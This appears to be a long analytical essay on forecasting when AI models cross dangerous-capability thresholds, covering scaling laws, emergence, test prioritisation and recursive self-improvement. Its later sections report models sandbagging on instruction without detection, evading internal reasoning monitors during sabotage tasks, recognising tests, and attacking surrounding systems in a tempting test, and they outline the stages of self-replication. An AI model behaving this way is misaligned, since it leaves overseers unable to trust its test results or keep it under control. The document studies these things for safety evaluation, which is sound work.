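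Part of this smoothness comes from averaging, which can hide jumps on individual tasks, as it can in exam scores. The tasks are also a limited sample. Ord notes that METR could score all of them automatically, that none required working with other agents, and that resource limits were lax. METR says it has too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates, such as 95%.

AISI measures a similar horizon for cyber tasks, at 80% success and with at most 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

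The evidence on whether Mythos Preview was off trend is mixed. It was close to the existing trend in METR's software data, where including it shortens AISI's estimate of the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. It was well above trend on AISI's cyber tasks, but those tasks can no longer measure its time horizon accurately. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so its horizon could be slightly above 12 hours or far above it.

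In May, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that by December, after the Astra results, AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow. That makes an isolated break less likely. But the newer results come from a different test, so they don't establish how far Mythos Preview was above the old trend.

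### Why these jumps can't be credited to pretraining

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pretraining loss or architecture, because the models also differ in reinforcement learning (the later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) and in how well they use tools and long token budgets.

Reinforcement learning alone can greatly lengthen the horizon, with no change in pretraining loss. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't execute even four steps in one turn without writing out its reasoning. R1, which DeepSeek made by training the same pretrained network to reason, executed more than 100, at least 25 times as many.

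The number of tokens a model can use also matters. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models from several generations far larger token budgets than tests usually allow. At large budgets, newer models generally solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Two models can therefore score about the same on a test with a small budget even though the newer one would do better with a large budget.

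Horizons have also grown too fast for pretraining loss to explain easily. If errors per step fell in proportion to reducible loss, halving them would take about 49 times the training compute under the re-fitted scaling law. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the horizon would double only about every 33 months. With Hamilton's $k = 0.6$, doubling the horizon would still take ten times the compute and 20 months, compared with the 4 to 7 months observed. Errors on particular steps can fall faster than average loss, as the recall results showed, so this doesn't prove that later training caused the faster growth. But it does mean that a developer can't infer a lower loss from a longer horizon.

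The two Mythos checkpoints also performed differently, even though they are versions of one model and presumably share an architecture. The newer checkpoint completed six attacks, up from three, and solved a second network that the older one had never solved. AISI doesn't say what changed between them.

Sinha and colleagues found one hint that architecture affects performance on long tasks. Qwen3-Next, which has a hybrid architecture, executed more steps than larger models that use attention alone. But the models also differed in training. To measure the effect of architecture, a developer would have to give both designs the same later training, tools and token budget, then compare how many steps they complete and how often they finish the task.

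## Forecasting whether the next model will cross a threshold

Before a full-size training run, a developer has no finished model to test, so it has to forecast what the model will be able to do. Developers usually extrapolate from a ladder, a series of small models with the same architecture as the planned one.

1. Train the new architecture at several widely spaced sizes, on the text that the full-size model will use.
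2. Fit a scaling law to their pretraining losses and extend it to the planned compute.
3. Measure each small model's answer loss on the task, and fit a curve from pretraining loss to answer loss.
4. Fit a second curve from answer loss to accuracy, and read off the accuracy of the full-size model.

The second curve is usually S-shaped. If $\ell$ is the answer loss, $c$ the score at chance and $a$ the highest score a model can reach, then

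$$\text{accuracy} = c + \frac{a-c}{1+e^{(\ell-\ell_0)/w}}$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the answer loss at the halfway point, and a smaller $w$ makes the curve steeper. To estimate $\ell_0$ and $w$, the developer needs some models that are partway up the curve. If every small model scores at chance, any curve that starts to rise at a lower answer loss than theirs fits equally well.

Training a ladder of smaller models takes little compute compared with the full run. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, if the amount of text grows in proportion to the model. They also found that lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut the squared error of their loss predictions by 98%. Even so, separate fits gave widely different predictions for models far larger than the ones used to make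 the fits.

### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts of loss and coding ability. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models that had used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code.

The coding forecast was for HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. This time the small models had used up to 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI fitted the average logarithm of their pass rates:

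$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

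OpenAI showed that a developer can forecast a partly developed skill using a thousandth of the compute. But the forecast excluded the problems most like a task stuck at chance. It also predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which doesn't determine the average pass rate. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its average pass rate is 50%. If it always solves one and solves the other a quarter of the time, the average logarithm is the same, but the average pass rate is 62.5%.

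OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet without being misled by its outcome. Performance on it had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta predicted accuracy on the ARC Challenge science questions from compute, without using pretraining loss. It used smaller models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, trained with $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP. Meta fitted a linear relation between compute and answer loss, then an S-shaped curve from answer loss to accuracy. The full-size model used $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 3,800 times the largest compute budget among the smaller models, and scored only slightly above the forecast.

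To fit the S-shaped curve, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which had trained with more compute than the models in the ladder. Llama 2 had a different tokenizer and training text, but nearly the same architecture. A developer with a new architecture has no earlier large models that share it, so it would have to use the old architecture's curve without knowing whether the new one follows it.

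### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in accuracy

Suppose the developer forecasts a loss of 1.97 nats for the invented architecture, with a standard error of 0.01 nats. Under the re-fitted scaling law, that error is equivalent to a factor of about 1.4 in compute. The table shows how it affects the forecast accuracy on three tasks, where accuracy is an S-shaped function of pretraining loss. Accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as loss falls by 0.022 nats on the two steep curves and by 0.088 nats on the gentle one.

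| Pretraining loss | Steep curve, halfway at 1.97 | Steep curve, halfway at 1.90 | Gentle curve, halfway at 1.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 (old model) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 18% |
| 1.98 | 12% | 0.0% | 38% |
| 1.97 | 50% | 0.0% | 50% |
| 1.96 | 88% | 0.0% | 62% |

Close to a steep threshold, an error of 0.01 nats changes the forecast from 50% to 12% or 88%. For the task whose halfway point is 1.90, the same error does not visibly change the forecast, and the developer can confidently predict failure.

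The gentle curve is about as steep as GPT-3's rise in accuracy on three-digit addition. The steep curves are an extreme case, in which most of the rise takes little more than a doubling of compute.

The loss forecast is only one source of error. Let $g$ be the curve from pretraining loss to answer loss, and $h$ the curve from answer loss to accuracy. If the errors are small and independent, the variance of the accuracy forecast is approximately

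$$\sigma_A^2 \approx h'(\ell)^2\left[g'(L)^2\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_g^2\right] + \sigma_h^2$$

where $\sigma_L$ is the error in forecast loss, and $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_h$ are the errors in the two curves.

Answer loss fell about four times as fast as pretraining loss between two of the Llama models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained, so $g'$ is about 4, and an error of 0.01 in the pretraining loss forecast becomes an error of about 0.04 in answer loss. But at equal pretraining loss, their Mamba and Llama models differed in answer loss by as much as 0.16. If this difference came from the architectures, using the wrong architecture's curve could cause an error four times as large as the one from the loss forecast, and a more precise loss forecast would barely help.

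### How often the trend is regular

Extrapolation also requires a regular trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and others. They found a close linear fit between task score and a simple transformation of loss, such as its exponential, on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear curve, had no trend, or jumped suddenly.

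Small changes in how researchers measured loss or set up a test could change the trend. For example, they compared models trained on two large text collections, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. At equal loss, the RedPajama models seemed to do better when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed better when they measured it on code in 100 programming languages.

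Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them showed different trends. On CommonsenseQA, for example, scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses.

The 61% of tasks outside the 39% figure may still be possible to forecast. A score that rises suddenly may follow an S-shaped curve, which a developer could extrapolate after seeing part of the rise. Lourie and colleagues also note that they used data from only two studies and that better methods may make forecasts more reliable.

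These irregular trends are compatible with the finding that models trained on the same data have similar abilities at equal loss. Two architectures could follow the same curve of ability against loss even if neither has reached the part where it bends. A developer could then use loss to choose the better architecture without being able to predict which abilities it will have.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast

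A model's score on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. In a 2024 paper on predicting downstream capabilities, Schaeffer and colleagues studied five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the score tracked training compute as they converted the model's probabilities into a right-or-wrong answer.

On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. The correct option's share of the probability given to all the listed options had a correlation that high for about 40%. Accuracy correlated with compute even more weakly. The Brier score didn't restore the correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options.

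A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% answers correctly if three wrong options have 20% each, but incorrectly if one wrong option has 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models often gave more probability to both correct and wrong options. For the same probability on the correct option, the total probability of the wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude.

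Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the model's answer if either is close in probability to the correct one, so the effects don't cancel. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every option on every question, but did not test whether this works.

Meta's forecast for the same benchmark was close even though it used only the correct answer, so the problem doesn't make every forecast inaccurate. But a developer who needs a reliable warning should prefer open-ended questions, where it can forecast the loss on a known correct answer or count successful attempts.

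### Repeated sampling

Two methods test for early signs of an ability in models that seem to lack it. One is PassUntil, which Hu and colleagues used to measure very low success rates by sampling repeatedly until a model succeeds $r$ times. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$.

Their formula for success against model size becomes a straight line after taking logarithms twice:

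$$\ln(-\ln P) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N$$

They fitted this line to models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rates of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They tried fitting one line per test and one line per question. Where a question had too few successes, they estimated the success rate from the model's loss on the correct answer.

| Test | Measured | One line for the test | One line per question |
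|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and other text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The separate lines did better on three of the four tests. However, the predictions covered only a small increase in scale: the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and proportionally more training text, so it used about 2.6 times as much compute. That is close to the 2.7-fold gain in the invented example, so PassUntil could be useful there if the new architecture affects the task the same way extra compute does.

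The method doesn't yet work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements. It would also underestimate performance on tasks with accelerated emergence, because their success rates rise faster than the straight line predicts. It also needs at least some successes, and on three of the eight tasks with unusual patterns, one or two of the smallest models had none in 100,000 attempts.

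Cost also limits repeated sampling on long tasks. A developer can afford 100,000 samples of a short program, but not 100,000 attempts at a complete simulated attack, which would cost about $43 million at the price of GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network.

### Fine-tuning weaker models

The other method, from *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also works on multiple-choice tests. It relies on the shift that Snell and colleagues saw on GSM8K, where fine-tuning raised the loss threshold. More examples raise it further, so they modelled the threshold $\eta$ as a function of the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

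$$\eta(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The researchers took checkpoints with different losses from a single training run of a 3-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned them on different amounts of data. The smallest useful datasets often had only a few hundred examples. To predict the threshold without fine-tuning, the researchers set $D$ to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt.

They then withheld stronger checkpoints to see how early they could predict each threshold. The table compares the compute of the strongest model used in the earliest successful forecast with that of the first model past the threshold.

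| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

All of these fall far short of OpenAI's thousandfold forecast, but OpenAI was predicting how an already visible skill would improve, which is much easier than predicting when a new skill will first appear. The forecasts were also not fully consistent, since one on GSM8K failed between two that succeeded.

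A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, and many were much closer. But 0.1 nats is more than three times the gain in the invented example. Under the re-fitted scaling law, lowering the loss from 2.00 to 1.90 would take more than 80 times the compute. A successful forecast could therefore still be too imprecise to tell whether the next model in that example would cross the threshold.

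Snell and colleagues also tried a task that all the available models were failing. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04%, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. From their fitted curve, they forecast that scores would start to rise once loss fell about 0.15 nats below the largest model's, at around 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the forecast against.

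Nobody knows whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the network or reveals an ability that is already there. The method may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Fine-tuning a model on one step of an attack would not necessarily show when it could complete the whole attack.

### Newer methods and what developers report

Several newer methods use more than an average loss and a fitted curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a separate neural network to predict a range of future accuracies from past accuracies and the losses on individual tokens. It can use changes that the average loss hides, but for a new architecture there would be few past runs to learn from. Berti and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhang and others that looked for proxy tasks, which are simpler tasks whose scores correlate strongly with the ability of interest.

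*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) warns against assuming that one fixed curve links an intermediate measure, such as answer loss, to accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that answer loss requires a closed set of answers and may not track the performance people care about. Both problems are probably worse for agents that can complete a task in many ways.

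Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tries to predict when an ability will appear in a training run from earlier signs inside the network. Howe tested the method on ten runs designed so that the ability could never appear. A simple warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten, but a rule that combined several signs gave none. The single-author preprint covers only small models and abilities whose mechanisms researchers already understand, so the method isn't ready to forecast success on a vulnerability-finding task.

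In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped others would too. *Small-Scale Experiments*, published in October 2026 by Lourie and colleagues at Meta and New York University, recommends a more limited use of small models. It argues that a researcher who only wants a better model can compare designs by loss without predicting their abilities. A developer worried about a dangerous ability still needs to know when it will appear.

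### What a new architecture breaks

Both Meta and Snell et al. made their forecasts with transformers that differed mainly in size and training text. A new architecture may have a different relationship between loss and accuracy, particularly on tasks such as recall, where architectures have differed before. The developer also has only a few small runs of the new design, so it may have no models in the range of loss where accuracy rises. And if the architecture's advantage grows with scale, forecasts from small models will underestimate it.

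One solution is to forecast the loss and answer loss of an intermediate model from the smaller ones, then train it with perhaps a tenth of the planned compute. If its loss is clearly below the forecast, the advantage may be growing with scale, and the developer should lower the loss forecast for the full-size model. If the loss matches the forecast but the answer loss doesn't, the curve borrowed from the old architecture is probably wrong.

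The intermediate model may also be the first to show a nonzero success rate, which would let the developer use PassUntil. Testing this model can't rule out a change between a tenth of the compute and the full amount, but that tenfold gap is much smaller than the 3,800-fold gap in Meta's forecast.

### Stating the chance of crossing

A single predicted score hides most of this uncertainty, so the developer should state the probability that the new model will cross the threshold. Suppose $\hat{L}$ is the forecast loss and $\hat{\eta}$ the estimated threshold. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, then

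$$P(\text{cross}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\hat{\eta}-\hat{L}}{\sqrt{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_\eta^2+\sigma_T^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma_\eta$ is the error in the threshold for the old architecture, and $\sigma_T$ allows for a different threshold in the new one.

Suppose the fine-tuning method puts the threshold for the vulnerability-finding task at 1.95 nats, with a standard error of 0.05. A standard error of that size would put most estimates within 0.1 nats of the truth, as in Snell and colleagues' successful forecasts. The difference between Mamba and Llama suggests that $\sigma_T$ is about 0.04, and $\sigma_L$ is 0.01 as before. The combined error is then about 0.065 nats, and the chance of crossing is 38%. A perfect loss forecast would still leave the chance at 38%, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the threshold.

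If the test was large enough to detect a low success rate, the old model's failure means that the old architecture's threshold must be below 2.00. Excluding higher values reduces the chance of crossing to 28%. This is still a rough estimate, because it depends on the assumed errors and leaves out random variation between training runs.

For a task with an estimated threshold of 1.85, the same calculation gives only a 3% chance of crossing. But if the developer is watching 20 such tasks and their errors are independent, there is a 46% chance that the model will cross at least one threshold. In practice, the tasks would share some errors. For example, if the loss is lower than forecast, the model becomes more likely to cross every threshold.

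Crossing a threshold means only that the score starts to rise, so the developer should also forecast how likely the new model is to reach a high success rate. If the old architecture would succeed half the time at a loss of 1.90, the same assumptions give the new model about a 12% probability of succeeding at least that often. Before training starts, the developer could record a 28% probability that the new model will score above chance on the vulnerability-finding task and a 12% probability that it will succeed on at least half of its attempts. The developer could also record the exact test, harness and number of attempts.

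## Which dangerous capabilities to test first, and when

A developer can't forecast and test every dangerous ability with equal care before each release. If sharp thresholds exist, it should start with the abilities where a jump could do harm before anyone could react.

### Four criteria for ranking capabilities

1. Does harm require completing every step? If it does, the danger can stay close to zero while a model improves at each step, then rise quickly. If single steps do harm by themselves, the danger grows more gradually.
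2. Is one success enough? An attacker who needs to succeed only once can use a model that usually fails.
3. Can testers measure partial progress? If they can, they may see a threshold coming while the final score is still zero.
4. Do defenders have time to respond after the first sign? A jump matters less if there are months in which to repair systems or restrict access.

The second criterion changes how much a small gain matters. If an attacker makes $m$ independent attempts and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^m$. Suppose a model completes an attack 0.5% of the time, and a new architecture cuts its errors per step by 16.4%, the same percentage by which reducible loss falls in the invented example. The success rate rises to 1.2%, a change few tests would detect. But over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises by 31 points,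 from 39% to 70%, whereas the same cut in errors could add at most 7 points on a single attempt. Real attempts on one target tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true rise would be smaller.

| Capability | Must every step succeed? | Is one success enough? | Can testers measure partial progress? | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | For a full intrusion, though one exploit is also dangerous | Often | Yes, by steps completed or flaws exploited | Hours or days |
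| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, for a contagious agent | Yes, but only with slow laboratory trials | Weeks or months before release, little afterwards |
| Self-replication | Yes | Only if the copies can keep copying themselves | Yes, by stage | Depends on how fast copies spread |
| Concealment and test awareness | The model has to fool every check | One undetected act of sabotage could be | Poorly, because the ability distorts the test | Possibly none |

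These answers put concealment first, because a model that can hide its abilities makes every other test result unreliable. Cyber attack comes second because attackers can retry easily and act fast. Biological and chemical weapons come third. Self-replication comes last because it needs many of the same skills as a cyber attack, so cyber tests should give some warning of it. The criteria leave out how much harm a success would do, so a developer more concerned about an epidemic than a stolen database could reasonably test for biological weapons first.

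### Cyber attack

The best evidence of a recent change comes from OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. A model reaches Critical, the highest cyber level, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

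OpenAI first treated a model as High, the level below Critical, in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical for Astra, based on expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. It was the first model to do so, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

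Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During this test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and, on a hardened operating system, gained full control from an ordinary user account.

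This is strong evidence of a large rise between two models, but it doesn't locate a threshold in pretraining loss. OpenAI doesn't give either model's loss, and the models also differ in later training. OpenAI drew the line between High and Critical, so crossing it doesn't imply that any underlying trend changed. OpenAI's public assessment changed suddenly partly because the evidence arrived within a few days of testing.

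Anthropic's latest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, differ less from their immediate predecessor, Mythos 5. In their September 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests and risks), Anthropic calls their cyber abilities the strongest of any model it has released, but says they "meet or exceed" those of Mythos 5 across its internal tests, which sounds like a modest step. Mythos 5.1 does far better than Claude Opus 5, however, on almost every cyber test in the card. The size of the apparent jump therefore depends on which earlier model is used for comparison.

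### Biological and chemical weapons

Language models do very well on written biology tests, but someone making a biological weapon also has to work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether models help with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

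The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of the group without. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the models had roughly tripled the completion rate. It therefore rules out a very large benefit from those models, but not a moderate one.

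The group with language models did appear to make more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and this group was ahead on all but the final step of assembling DNA. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance ($P$ = 0.059). After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model's help makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

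If that benefit multiplied across three tasks, completing all three would become about 2.9 times as likely. Hong and colleagues estimate only 1.3 times. Their estimate is probably lower because the hardest task stops most people, whatever help they get with the others. Assembling DNA may be that task, since the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. A later model that stopped making those mistakes could raise the completion rate much more than its general improvement would suggest.

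The trial shows that a developer who counts only completed workflows could miss real progress. It doesn't show a threshold in how much models help as they become more capable, because it tested only one generation of models. Those models are now more than a year old.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds in this area. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. In July 2026, Anthropic decided to treat Opus 5 as having crossed only the lower threshold. Whether a model has crossed either threshold is a judgement about what it could enable, and neither threshold corresponds to a known loss or test score.

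### Self-replication

A model could spread without human help only if it completed every step: obtaining money or computing power, copying its own weights (its parameters), starting the copy on another machine and keeping it running.

Self-replication has a real threshold that does not depend on how testers score the answers. Suppose each running copy creates $R$ new ones on average before somebody shuts it down. If $R$ is 0.9, the line always dies out, after about ten copies in total on average. If $R$ is 1.1 and the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution, the line has an 18% chance of never dying out. A slightly better model, or slightly slower action by defenders, can raise $R$ from 0.9 to 1.1. Defenders can also push it back below 1.

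AISI tested the separate stages in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that it published in April 2025. Given ten attempts at a task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions. That is a low bar, because a model that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts would meet it. The models tested could rent cloud computers and copy weights from poorly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

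In December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. We can't tell from two endpoints whether the rise was smooth. The average also covers separate skills, and a model that does well on most of them may still be unable to replicate because it fails at one. To estimate how close $R$ is to 1, a tester would have to run the whole replication sequence in a closed network and count the copies.

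### Concealment and awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test could do worse on purpose, which is called sandbagging. If models suddenly got better at sandbagging, their other dangerous abilities could appear to fall or stay flat.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports the most worrying recent result. When OpenAI's researchers instructed Astra to underperform and avoid being caught, it did so without detection. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI relies partly on programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information.

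OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary text, and suggests that evasion may therefore be limited to tasks needing little reasoning. It also found Astra less inclined than Sol to break rules. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned problem, Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. These results show how willing the models are to misbehave, not whether they can sandbag when instructed to. A model that can recognise a test might also behave better during it, so Astra's result on this test is less reassuring than it looks.

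Before Astra, Anthropic had already reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Claude Opus 4.6*. None of this evidence shows a threshold, because nobody has published measurements of how concealment changes with loss or compute. The important threshold would be the point where a low test score stops being evidence of low ability.

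Developers can reduce the problem by testing a model right after pretraining, before later training shapes its behaviour. At that stage it has had less chance to learn to respond strategically to tests. Measuring the probability it gives to a known correct solution also leaves little room for deliberate refusal. Fine-tuning on the task is another check. If a little training raises the score a lot, the original score understated what the model could do.

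### Automation of AI research

For most dangerous abilities, completing some task marks success. AI research is different because the main danger is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, people might be more likely to lose control of them. According to METR (2026), a more immediate reason to study the loop is that forecasts of all other abilities depend on whether progress will accelerate.

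Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the loop would sustain its own acceleration. They write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The invented architecture's compute-equivalent gain of 2.7 would multiply $A$ by 2.7. $\dot A$ is the rate at which $A$ improves, and $C$ is the capability of the resulting AI. An elasticity, $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$, is the percentage change in $Y$ when $X$ rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

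$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The second measures how much better methods speed up research by making AI more capable. If the total is above 1, a 1% improvement in methods speeds up further improvement by more than 1%, so the growth rate rises even with no extra researchers or computers. If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls unless people add more resources.

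To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three measurable quantities:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

$R$ is total research effort, which combines researchers, experiments and AI assistance, and $g_A$ and $g_R$ are growth rates. By their estimate, efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the first factor is about 1. They measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and on that scale the third factor is about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if one extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

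Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point actually raises productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI help. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point because the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. In logarithms, the three factors multiply to about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

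The 9% estimate may be too high, because engineers probably overestimate their own gains and faster coding doesn't speed up all of research equally. But it is also an average over the whole period, so the return could have been higher toward the end. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, the return over those points would have been 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also note that OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models rose a hundredfold in six months. The data they use for research effort mostly predate that rise.

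On this calibration, a single architecture that gave a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency would add about 6.5 ECI points. At 9% per point, that would raise research productivity by about 75%. With the product still below 1, each further round of progress would be smaller than the last, so the loop would produce a burst of progress but wouldn't sustain itself.

The loop would still pose a risk just below the threshold. If the product of the three factors, $x$, stays constant and training compute doesn't grow, efficiency eventually grows $1/(1-x)$ times as fast as it would without AI help. That is 2.3 times as fast at $x = 0.56$, 5 times at 0.8 and 10 times at 0.9. If the product rose gradually, a developer could therefore expect research to speed up noticeably before the loop became self-sustaining.

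Several bottlenecks could keep the loop weak. Suppose training requires two kinds of algorithm whose compute requirements add up, and AI improves only one of them. Once that one needs almost no compute, improving it further barely reduces the total, so growth that looked runaway would prove temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can check whether an idea works using few resources, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to verify. They also discuss evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that many past improvements helped mainly at large scale. If that continues, better algorithms will bring limited gains until developers have the compute to use them.

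*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest by picking only the low-hanging fruit. Results on a real optimisation task are consistent with this comparison so far. Volunteers had sped up the training of a small language model 33-fold through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder.

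Anthropic has a threshold for this ability too. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. The second condition could be met before the loop sustained itself. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 met neither condition. When it assessed Opus 4.6 in February, it acknowledged that its earlier threshold for AI research was becoming harder to rule out confidently, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Regularly measuring research productivity would probably give better warning than one more test score.

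### What triggers a new test

Some early safety policies tied tests to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. A model trained with three times the compute and methods three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute. A more efficient architecture therefore raises effective compute even if the developer uses no extra hardware.

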